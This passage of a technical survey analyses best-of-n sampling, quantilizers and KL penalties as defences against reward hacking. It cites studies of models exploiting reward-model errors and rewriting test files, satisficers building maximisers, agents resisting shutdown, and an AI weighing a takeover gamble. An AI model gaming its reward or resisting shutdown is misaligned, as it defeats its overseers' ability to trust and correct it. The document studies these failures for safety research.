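Sriraman and Block measure quality by win rate, the probability that the chosen reply is truly better than an ordinary one from the same model. By this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, and they expect developers to keep using it. However, win rate doesn't measure how badly a reply loses. If one reply in a hundred is disastrous, the win rate falls by at most one percentage point. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that best-of-n does well by this measure because rare, large errors hardly affect the win rate, and those are the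 errors quantilization is meant to contain.

### True quality as n grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how best-of-n sampling affects true quality. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of replies. They then ran best-of-n with a small model's score as the proxy and treated the gold score as the true quality.

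The gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the proxy kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the divergence from the original model, they found that the gain in gold score follows

gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Because divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the decline is slow. If quality peaked at n = 20, it would return to its starting level at around n = 10,000.

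Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart effects. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They warn that their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so the curve may not hold for models that can.

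Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tried values of n up to 8,192. The best gain in true quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

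Their theory also implies that n should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. The possible gain depends on the smaller of the divergence from the original model, which is about log n − 1, and the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. If n grows faster than the relevant data, the extra selection risks exploiting errors in the reward model.

The evidence that the curve is flat is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape. For the smallest reward model, a logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of the logarithm (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). Aouad and colleagues also found each peak using the gold score, which a developer doesn't have. Their theory assumes that true quality follows a bell curve, so it doesn't cover rare disasters.

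### Coverage and a pessimistic alternative

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, attribute the rise and fall to two opposing errors. One comes from drawing too few replies to find a good one. The number needed depends on coverage, which compares γ with a target policy that gives good replies. Coverage is the average, over the target's replies, of how many times more likely each reply is under the target than under γ, so a high figure means that good replies are rare. If 5% of a model's replies are correct and the target draws only from those, in the same proportions, coverage is 20.

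The other error comes from over-selection. Let e be the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reward model on ordinary replies. Since no reply becomes more than n times likelier, the average squared error on the selected replies is at most ne², and the average error is at most e√n. Up to constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the target policy is therefore at most

coverage/n + e√n.

The best n balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall proportional to e^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better in general, while the best possible method has a shortfall proportional to e. If e = 0.001, the shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring the other factors. The gap closes when no single reply is much more likely under the target than the average suggests, as in the example with correct and incorrect answers.

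Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, works in two steps.

1. Draw a batch of replies and find the cut-off λ at which the average excess of the scores above λ equals a chosen number β. Replies below λ count as zero excess.
2. Go through the replies one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its excess. Return the first one accepted, or an unselected draw if the batch runs out.

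With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β = 0.02, the pessimistic rule's cut-off is 0.8. The probability ratio rises steadily from zero at that score to 10 at a score of 1. The average score is 0.93, which is between the averages for best-of-10 and the quantilizer with q = 0.1. All three methods have the same largest ratio, but the pessimistic rule has a smaller average squared ratio than the quantilizer (6.7 against 10), so it suits a designer who knows the typical size of the reward model's errors.

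This rule is more exposed to forged scores than a quantilizer, which uses only the order of the scores. It favours a reply in proportion to how far the reply's score exceeds the cut-off, so the rule's guarantee depends on a known maximum score, which a developer would have to enforce.

Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic rule on mathematics and science questions with four reward models. With the language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 draws, it had higher average accuracy than best-of-n in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. Its advantage was clearest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the weakest reward model. Best-of-n lowered accuracy there by 5.6% relative to an unselected reply, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n did slightly better, raising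 accuracy by 13.1% against 12.4% for the pessimistic rule.

The comparison favours the pessimistic rule, because the researchers used its best value of β but left n at 8,192. Sriraman and Block note that best-of-n with a well-tuned n was mostly competitive, either giving better results or needing fewer draws.

### Softening the choice

Another remedy is soft best-of-n, which doesn't always choose the top-scoring reply. It draws n replies and picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/temperature). With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and a temperature of 1, it picks the three replies 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. The method approaches ordinary best-of-n as the temperature falls to zero, and imitation as the temperature rises. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that as n grows at a fixed temperature, the method approaches the best possible trade-off between expected score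 and Kullback–Leibler divergence. It still can't make any reply more than n times as likely as under the original model, because it always returns one of the n draws.

Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, arrive at soft best-of-n while trying to protect the privacy of people whose judgements train a reward model. Someone who queries the system repeatedly might work out whether a particular judgement was in the training data, so the method adds random noise to each score before choosing the response with the highest noisy score. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly soft best-of-n, with the noise scale as the temperature.

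The privacy guarantee, called differential privacy, also limits probability ratios. With a privacy budget of b, changing one person's data can't make any reply more than eᵇ times as likely. This restricts manipulation as well as snooping. At b = 0.8, one person who submits false preferences can multiply a reply's probability by at most about 2.2. The protection weakens quickly against groups, since the limit for ten colluding people is e⁸, or about 3,000.

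Jain and colleagues prove that privacy can be added without reducing quality, up to constant factors, because some noise is useful anyway to protect against errors in the reward model. In their example, this holds for any privacy budget above about 0.8. The threshold depends on coverage, which a developer usually doesn't know, so the researchers also designed a private version of the pessimistic rule.

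The table gives some of their results for Phi-3-Mini with 4,096 draws, as percentage changes in accuracy relative to an unselected reply. MMLU and MATH are also sets of test questions.

| Task and reward model | Best-of-n | With Gumbel noise | Pessimistic | Private pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Oasst (1.4B) | −5.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K, Llama (3B) | 7.6 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| MMLU, Llama (3B) | −12.7 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
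| MATH, Llama (3B) | 10.8 | 9.1 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

All three gentler rules removed the harm that best-of-n caused in some cases. Where best-of-n worked well, noise reduced performance by at most one to two percentage points. But the results depend on some unidentified detail of the set-up. For MMLU with the Llama reward model, Huang and colleagues reported a gain of 25.4% from best-of-n with twice as many draws, while Jain and colleagues reported a loss of 12.7%, although both used Phi-3-Mini on mathematics and chemistry questions. Neither group tested the finite-sample quantilizer, so these experiments support softer selection in general more than quantilization in particular.

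Softening has helped less with robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The researchers fixed n at 75 and tried four degrees of softening on 60 cases, ten times each. They call the benefit modest, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety violations under every kind of scoring error.

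The right amount of softening may vary from prompt to prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates how slowly the highest scores thin out for each prompt, then selects aggressively when they thin out quickly (a light tail) and cautiously when they thin out slowly (a heavy tail). The paper reports better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. This approach fits El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis of heavy-tailed errors, but a heavy tail could also come from a few excellent replies rather than from errors, and the two causes can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

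*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of replies about which the reward model is uncertain. For questions with a definite final answer, *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly resamples from the replies already drawn and returns the answer that most often scores highest, so a single overrated reply is less likely to decide the result.

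### Choosing n

The ε/q rule also applies to best-of-n sampling, so n should be at most r/ε to keep the risk of a bad reply below r. If one reply in 10,000 is bad and the developer accepts a risk of 1%, n can be as high as 100.

Raising n further is seldom worthwhile. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that extra draws bring diminishing returns while using ever more compute. Going from 10 draws to 20 raises the average rank from 0.91 to 0.95, but going from 100 to 200 raises it only from 0.990 to 0.995. Each doubling also roughly doubles the risk of a rare bad reply.

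Developers can look for the point at which true quality starts to fall, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the hacking threshold. The threshold can be low. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which quality fell once n went above 16. A quarter of the preference labels in that experiment were wrong, which is about the rate at which real annotators disagree. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking, before release, how well the reward model's highest scores match the truth, which requires an independent source of correct judgements.

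A threshold based on average quality can still be too high for rare harms. Suppose one reply in 10,000 reads very well but leaks a customer's password. At n = 100, up to 1% of the replies sent would contain a leak. Leaks at that rate might hardly change the average score, and a test on 128 prompts, the number Aouad and colleagues used, would miss them more than a quarter of the time.

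## Penalties for leaving the reference model

Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged and selects among its replies. Developers more often retrain the model so that high-scoring replies become likelier in the first place. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes replies, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the network to favour the ones that scored well. On its own, this training tends towards replies that exploit the reward model's errors. The usual recipe therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen earlier copy, the reference model:

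average proxy score − β × distance from the reference model.

The weight β sets how strongly distance is penalised, and the reference model supplies γ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the program often estimates the distance token by token, from the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to each token. The reward model usually scores the reply only once it is complete.

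### Three measures of distance

All three measures below use the probability ratio P(y)/γ(y), where P is the trained model and y is a reply.

- The largest ratio is the maximum of P(y)/γ(y) over all replies. A quantilizer limits this one.
- The chi-squared divergence is the average ratio over the trained model's own replies, minus 1: χ² = Σ P(y) × P(y)/γ(y) − 1.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio over the same replies: KL = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/γ(y)). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

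RLHF normally penalises KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each reply has become than under the reference model, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. A reply that becomes a million times more likely therefore counts as a million in the chi-squared average but only 13.8 in the KL average.

If γ gives a reply zero probability, all three measures become infinite if the trained model produces it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, notes that a KL penalty therefore rules out such replies. But a language model normally gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so this excludes very few replies.

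### The best policy under a KL penalty

Write s(y) for the proxy score of reply y. If the trained model gives y slightly more probability, the objective changes at the rate

s(y) − β(log(P(y)/γ(y)) + 1).

At the optimum this rate must be the same for every reply, because otherwise moving probability from a reply with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would help. So log(P(y)/γ(y)) equals s(y)/β plus a constant, and

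P(y) = γ(y) × exp(s(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

The effect of a score is therefore exponential. Suppose bad replies make up one in a million of the reference model's replies, and all other replies have equal scores. With β = 0.1, bad replies that score one point higher than the rest become about 22,000 times likelier and make up 2.2% of the output. If they score two points higher, they make up 99.8%. Under a chi-squared penalty, a reply's probability relative to the reference model rises linearly with its score, as in the pessimistic rule for best-of-n. With the same β, bad replies would become 6 times likelier with a one-point lead and 11 times likelier with a two-point lead. With a quantilizer, the size of the lead makes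 no difference.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar case, in which a judging model overrates bad outputs that make up a small fraction ε of the reference model's outputs. The judge looks accurate on the reference model's outputs because its average squared error there is proportional to ε. But with a penalty of weight β, most of the trained model's outputs are bad once the judge scores bad outputs above the others by more than β × log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 13.8β when ε is one in a million.

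Their remedy is to have experts label outputs that training might make more likely, instead of typical outputs. Suppose there are 1,000 different bad outputs, and each label corrects the judge's score for only the output it covers. By their theorem, about 20,000 well-chosen labels would correct all 1,000 with 95% probability. If the 1,000 bad outputs together make up one in a million typical outputs, and each appears once in a billion, even 1.8 billion labels on typical outputs would miss about 165 of them on average. A real judge would generalise from its corrections, so the difference in the number of labels needed should be smaller in practice. In their experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, labels chosen this way reduced reward hacking, while labels on typical outputs didn't.

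### How much a rare event can gain

A quantilizer with q = 0.37 makes every reply it keeps 2.7 times more likely, so its largest probability ratio is 2.7, its chi-squared divergence is 1.7, and its KL divergence is about 1 nat. For each measure, the table sets the limit at the quantilizer's value and shows the highest probability p that a bad event with ε = one in a million can reach. Training reaches this p when it uses all the change the limit allows to make the bad event more likely and scales down the probability of everything else by the same factor.

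| Limit | Budget | Condition on p | Largest p | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 2.7 | p ≤ 2.7ε | 0.0000027 | 2.7 times |
| Chi-squared | 1.7 | (p − ε)²/(ε(1 − ε)) ≤ 1.7, so p ≤ ε + √(1.7 × ε(1 − ε)) | 0.0013 | 1,300 times |
| KL | 1 nat | p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≤ 1 | 0.095 | 95,000 times |

These figures are worst cases. If training uses most of the allowed divergence on ordinary improvements, much less is left to raise the probability of the bad event. But the KL figure is plausible, because the KL-penalised optimum produces exactly that figure when the bad replies score 11.6β above the rest and the rest all score the same.

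To keep the bad event from becoming more than 2.7 times as likely, a KL limit would have to be about a millionth of a nat, which would allow almost no learning. A limit of 13.8 nats lets the bad event become certain. The teaching agent that learned to say nothing had a higher limit than that, 20 nats.

### When errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as true utility plus an error that can be negative, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang do. It examines whether a KL penalty can keep the error under control, and the answer again depends on the error's tail. The paper calls a tail heavy if it thins out more slowly than any exponential curve.

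Their main theorem is that if the proxy has a heavy tail under the reference model, some policy can reach any average score while keeping its KL divergence from the reference model below any positive limit. To prove this, they choose a very high score t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, which adds about c or more to the average. Suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x³. With t = 1,000,000 and c = 100, the policy gives a reply scoring above t once in 10,000 times, which raises its average score by more than 100 points with a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats. Those replies are 100 trillion times as likely as under the reference model, so a limit on this ratio would have prevented the change. If the probability of a score above x is e^(−x) instead, the same method requires a KL divergence of about 100 nats, however large t is.

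The policy behaves like the reference model the other 9,999 times, so average true utility hardly changes if it has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for an enormous score with no gain in utility. They also prove that it can happen to a language model that writes one token at a time.

The result is much more encouraging when the error and true utility are independent, both have light tails, and true utility has no upper limit. Weakening the penalty then raises true utility without limit.

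Kwa and colleagues find the same divide for an agent that picks at random among options whose proxy value exceeds a threshold. Such an agent is a quantilizer whose q shrinks as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed enough, the agent's true utility falls back to the level of imitation as q approaches zero, much as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law case.

Even if the error has a light tail, hard selection on the proxy may not raise true utility without limit when the error depends on true utility. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, true utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero unless true utility is between −1 and 1, where it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of true utility, yet true utility approaches a finite limit as selection gets harder. Kwa and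 colleagues give this limit as 0. It should be 1, because options near the top of that range clear a high threshold most easily, but the limit is still finite, as they argue.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts roughly followed bell curves. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

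Because samples of this size reveal little about extreme scores, the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method originally designed to find prompts that defeat safety training. The best sequence scored only about 2.2, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it for 1% of replies would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

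This suggests light tails, but there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences and the search covered very few of them. The errors also probably depend on true utility. Kwa and colleagues suspect this dependence explains why true quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments even though reward models appear to have light tails. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't account for the success of RLHF.

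A developer can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward. This suits some tasks, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap would remove a stock-trading agent's incentive to pursue the largest gains and avoid the largest losses. Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that penalties based on Rényi divergence prevent the score from rising without limit for a class of reward distributions that includes some with heavy tails. The Rényi family includes the logarithm of 1 + χ².

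### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues base their guarantee on the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under that policy. The combination "proxy minus r times true reward" then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average of this combination by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), where χ² compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. Rearranging gives

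gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r,

with both gains in standard deviations.

For example, if scores are uniform and r = 0.9, a quantilizer with q = 0.37 raises the proxy by 1.09 standard deviations, and the square-root term subtracts 0.57. Dividing the difference by r gives a guaranteed gain in true reward of at least 0.58 standard deviations. With q = 0.1, the guaranteed gain falls to 0.28. If r is 0.5, even q = 0.37 guarantees no gain. The formula also suggests a penalty weight of √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, although a designer can only estimate r.

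The table compares KL and chi-squared penalties in the five settings that Laidlaw and colleagues tested. Each figure is the median true reward over five runs with the best penalty strength. The penalty applies to unusual visits and actions together in the first four rows, and to unusual replies in the chatbot row.

| Setting | Proxy | What the proxy gets wrong | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
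| Self-driving cars in traffic (thousands) | Average speed | Rises if the cars block the on-ramps | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Most costs of a policy | Omits the political cost of some decisions | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin control (thousands) | Health and cost | Puts too much weight on saving money | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | Tomatoes that look watered | All of them look watered from inside a sprinkler | 6.86 | 9.17 |
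| Chatbot | Score from a small reward model | Rewards nonsense; a larger model gives the true reward | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Chi-squared did better every time, but the difference was large only in the tomato setting. The chatbot gap of 0.13 is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. When the penalty covered states but not actions, KL had the better median in the traffic and pandemic settings, although its traffic results varied enormously between runs. In most of these settings, whether the penalty covers visits or only actions matters more than the choice between chi-squared and KL. Chi-squared also worked well over a wider range of penalty strengths.

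### Reasoning models and agents in 2025 and 2026

Many developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, have weakened the KL penalty or dropped it. They often train on tasks whose answers a program can check, using GRPO, which compares each reply's reward with the average for a group of replies to the same prompt. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists four recipes that omit the penalty and still perform well: DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported large improvements. In tests for Skywork-OR1, the penalty held the model so close to the reference that its score on a mathematics competition stopped rising, so the developers left it out.

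*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model whose developers removed the penalty for the second stage of reinforcement learning because they thought it would restrict exploration. *DeepTool* (2026) sets β to zero when training a tool-using model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model moved steadily further from the reference model during training.

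Most of these recipes also use clipping, which discourages large changes in a token's probability within one update. Clipping doesn't replace a reference model, because the changes multiply over many updates.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead uses KL divergence to keep a single student model close to more than ten specialists, each trained separately beforehand by reinforcement learning. If a coding specialist has learned to exploit its tests, the KL term pulls the student towards that exploit.

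Removing the penalty can also make training fail. In an experiment with rare rewards, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that errors increased during GRPO training without a KL term. That term measured distance from the recent policy that generated the training data, so it stabilised training without tying the model to its starting point.

Even developers who keep the penalty may implement one that differs from the formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that a common implementation pushes the model in a systematically wrong direction. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, correct implementations always performed better. DeepSeek corrected a related fault in its estimate of the penalty for V3.2.

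### What this means for reward hacking

A checker that only passes or fails replies gives every passing reply the same reward, so the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the probability of each by the same factor. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 38% of the time, a wrong answer that passes 2% of the time, and a failing answer 60% of the time. As β approaches zero, the optimum becomes 95% correct and 5% wrong but passing. A quantilizer with q = 0.4, the original pass rate, produces the same distribution, and no reply becomes more than 2.5 times as likely as before.

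Actual training can end up somewhere else. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each. At the start, about 13% of the network's accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem, training on the reward alone cut this to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64, the average was 16%, and individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose by 60 percentage points on average.

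This happens because all the problems share one set of parameters. Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on all of them, and rejecting it makes it less likely. The effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters. In the Countdown-Code experiments, models learned to rewrite the test file. That trick works on every task, so it is the kind of exploit that such training would amplify.

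Direct evidence also suggests that a modest KL penalty may not help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B against a judge that scored replies without reasoning first, using no penalty and then four penalty strengths (β from 0.001 to 0.1). Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar in every case. The researchers note that Gao and colleagues also found no measurable improvement from the penalty.

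In Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot results, by contrast, the best KL penalty raised the true reward from 9.16 to 16.81. Their models and judges were different, and they could pick the best of many penalty strengths because they had the true reward. A strong enough KL penalty probably does help, but a developer who sees only the proxy can't easily tell how strong it needs to be.

### Why developers want weak penalties

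A strong penalty also blocks new abilities. Suppose the reference model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts. A model held to a ratio limit of 2.7 can solve it at most 2.7 times in a million, and solving it half the time requires at least 6.2 nats of KL divergence from the reference model. All three measures depend only on probabilities, so they limit a rare proof as tightly as an equally rare disaster.

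*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how a strong penalty prevents the trained policy from improving much on the reference policy, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy. A weak penalty is therefore easiest to justify where the score is most reliable. DeepSeek's weaker penalties for mathematics fit this, since a program can usually check the final answer.

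Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that a fixed reference can fail even when the score is exactly right. The penalty must be very weak for a model to come close to the best possible reward. They construct a case in which the reference model gives the best reply at least one time in six, but basic reinforcement learning first makes that reply extremely rare while the average reward rises. Training then takes exponentially long to recover, because the KL penalty pulls the model strongly back towards the reference only after the best reply has become rare.

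Some researchers propose resetting the reference model to the latest version of the trained model at regular intervals. Each round can then use a strong penalty, which keeps good replies from becoming too rare, while many small improvements add up to a large one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that, in theory, k rounds have the same optimum as one round with a penalty k times weaker. In its experiments, however, training with resets reached a clearly higher true reward than a single round at a similar proxy score. The paper attributes the difference to the path training takes.

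Resetting the reference model removes the fixed baseline needed to limit rare harms. The probability ratios from successive rounds multiply, as they do when a model is retrained on its own best outputs. If each round can make an output at most 2.7 times as likely, ten rounds can make it about 20,000 times as likely as it was under the original reference model.

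## Other ways to limit optimisation

Quantilizers and divergence penalties limit how far an agent's behaviour can depart from a trusted reference. Other designs instead have the agent stop at a score that is good enough or aim for a particular score.

To compare them, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions. Of these, 999 are honest, with accurate scores spaced evenly from 0.2 to 100. The other is harmful, and a fraudster can give it any score. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes the harmful action at most 1% of the time.

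### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s because he thought optimising was too demanding for real decision-makers. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* (2023) gives his definition of a satisficer as an agent that searches the available options until it finds one whose return is above a threshold. The philosophy paper *We Are Optimizers* counters that accepting a good-enough option can be part of optimising overall, since it frees time for other things. Satisficing of that kind offers little safety, because a faster computer removes the agent's reason to stop searching early.

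Simon's rule doesn't specify the order of the search. If the agent draws actions from γ until one scores at least 90, it samples from the part of γ that passes the threshold, so it is a quantilizer with q equal to the share of γ that passes. In the example, 101 honest actions pass, so a harmful action with a false score above 90 has a 1 in 102 chance of being chosen.

But with a fixed threshold, q changes with the scores. If a competitor pushed every honest score below 90, the satisficer would keep drawing until it found the harmful action, while the quantilizer's risk would stay at 1%. A designer can cause the same failure by setting the threshold too high. At 99.9, only two honest actions pass along with the harmful one, so the risk is one in three, and above 100 the satisficer always takes the harmful action.

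### Could a satisficer build a maximiser?

The satisficer in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) accepts anything that brings expected utility up to a target. Armstrong objected that one way to reach the target is to build a maximiser and leave the work to it. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so building one should raise expected utility at least as much as building another satisficer. An agent that can rewrite itself may also find it easier to become a maximiser than to work out a complicated plan.

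A commenter described a case in which a satisficer has to turn itself into a maximiser to meet its target. Sally wants to win at least 9 paperclips on average in a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer, Sally would accept the 9, so she would average only 8.5. If she became a maximiser before the toss, she would hold out for the 10 and average 9. A satisficer that chose its whole strategy in advance wouldn't need to rewrite itself, but in this game it would behave exactly like a maximiser.

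The example needs a target that only the best strategy can reach. With a target of 8.5, Sally could stay as she is. The general argument shows that a satisficer would accept building a maximiser, which is weaker than the title's claim that it would want to. This is still a serious problem because nothing in the rule makes the agent find a safer option first.

MIRI's answer is that a quantilizer trains a powerful maximiser at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution γ does. This works well if γ describes people who rarely train such systems, such as shopkeepers, but less well if it describes machine-learning engineers. If 1% of the plans in γ involve training a powerful maximiser, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do so every time.

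The limit also applies only to the decision to build a new system, not to what that system does afterwards. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends its results to quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. Suppose an agent can bring about ten outcomes, but nine of them are possible only if nobody switches it off. If the proxy ranks the outcomes arbitrarily, the top tenth will be one of those nine 90% of the time, so quantilizing gives no protection against an agent that resists being switched off. Quantilizing could help if the base distribution γ came from people who seldom resist being stopped.

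### Capping the score

A designer can also cap the utility function, so that the agent gains nothing from exceeding a set amount. Another commenter on the 2011 post explained how this differs from Armstrong's satisficer. A gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips produces ten on average, so a satisficer with a target of 9 would accept it. The gamble is worth almost nothing to an agent that counts at most 9 paperclips in any outcome.

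A cap therefore protects against long shots with enormous promised rewards, but the agent still maximises its chance of reaching the cap. If an ordinary plan has a 99% chance of making the paperclips and seizing the factory raises that to 99.99%, the agent will seize the factory. It might also count its paperclips repeatedly to make sure they are all there.

A cap does not rule out actions whose false scores reach it. In the trading example, with a cap of 10 million, the rumour and the crash tie for first place, ahead of every honest trade. A cap of 8 million adds trading on borrowed money to the tie. With that lower cap, an agent that breaks ties in proportion to γ causes a crash 0.5% of the time.

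A cap works better when combined with a KL penalty. Under the penalty alone, bad replies that were originally one in a million but scored two points higher than ordinary replies ended up making up almost all of the output. If the designer caps the score at the level of the ordinary replies, the bad replies lose that advantage and stay at one in a million.

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a gentler version in which each extra unit of resources is worth less to the AI than the one before. If utility is the square root of resources, a guaranteed 4 units are worth 2, while a 10% chance of 100 units is worth only 1. Such an AI might accept a modest payment for revealing that it is misaligned instead of gambling on a takeover. A reader objected that such an AI would rebel only when it was almost sure to win, so people would get no warning from a failed attempt. The reply was that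 an AI's offer of evidence that it is misaligned would also be a warning.

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving an AI things it wants that are easy to provide, such as a high reward, so that it has less to gain by cheating. According to the essay, the AI might then try less hard, or a more ambitious goal might become its main motive. The method also probably won't be enough for AIs vastly more powerful than humanity, according to the essay.

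### Sampling close to the best

Armstrong's alternative to a quantile keeps every action whose score is within some percentage of the highest. One false score can move that threshold a long way. The table shows the effect in the example when the agent keeps every action within 10% of the highest score.

| False score | Threshold | Honest actions kept | Risk, within 10% of best | Risk, quantilizer with q = 0.1 |
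|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 101 | 1% | 1% |
| 105 | 94.5 | 56 | 1.8% | 1% |
| 110 | 99 | 11 | 8.3% | 1% |
| 112 | 100.8 | 0 | 100% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 0 | 100% | 1% |

The false score takes one of the quantilizer's hundred places and raises the lowest honest score it keeps from 90.1 to 90.2.

The near-best rule is much safer if the designer knows the highest possible score and enforces it. With a maximum of 100, the threshold can't rise above 90 and the risk stays near 1%. Armstrong's paperclip maker meets this condition because its utility can't exceed one.

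### Discarding the top of the ranking

Because badly inflated scores end up at the top, a designer might discard the top 1% of γ and sample from the next 10%. An agent following this rule would never take the harmful action if its score were a million. But a fraudster who knew the rule could choose a score of 95, and the risk would be 1% again. The agent would also lose its ten highest-ranked actions.

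If the designer knows only the average hidden cost under γ, the standard proof implies that they should not trim. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, doubts that a lower band would help much in practice and expects bad actions just above the 85th percentile too.

Trimming makes more sense when the designer has reason to expect large errors among the highest-rated options. The SatisfIA project on non-maximising agents, led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, simulated such a case in *Aspiration-based designs*. An agent divides a household's budget among several goods, but its estimates of their value are wrong by random factors. The researchers ranked 1,000 random budgets by these estimates and averaged the true utility at each rank over many runs.

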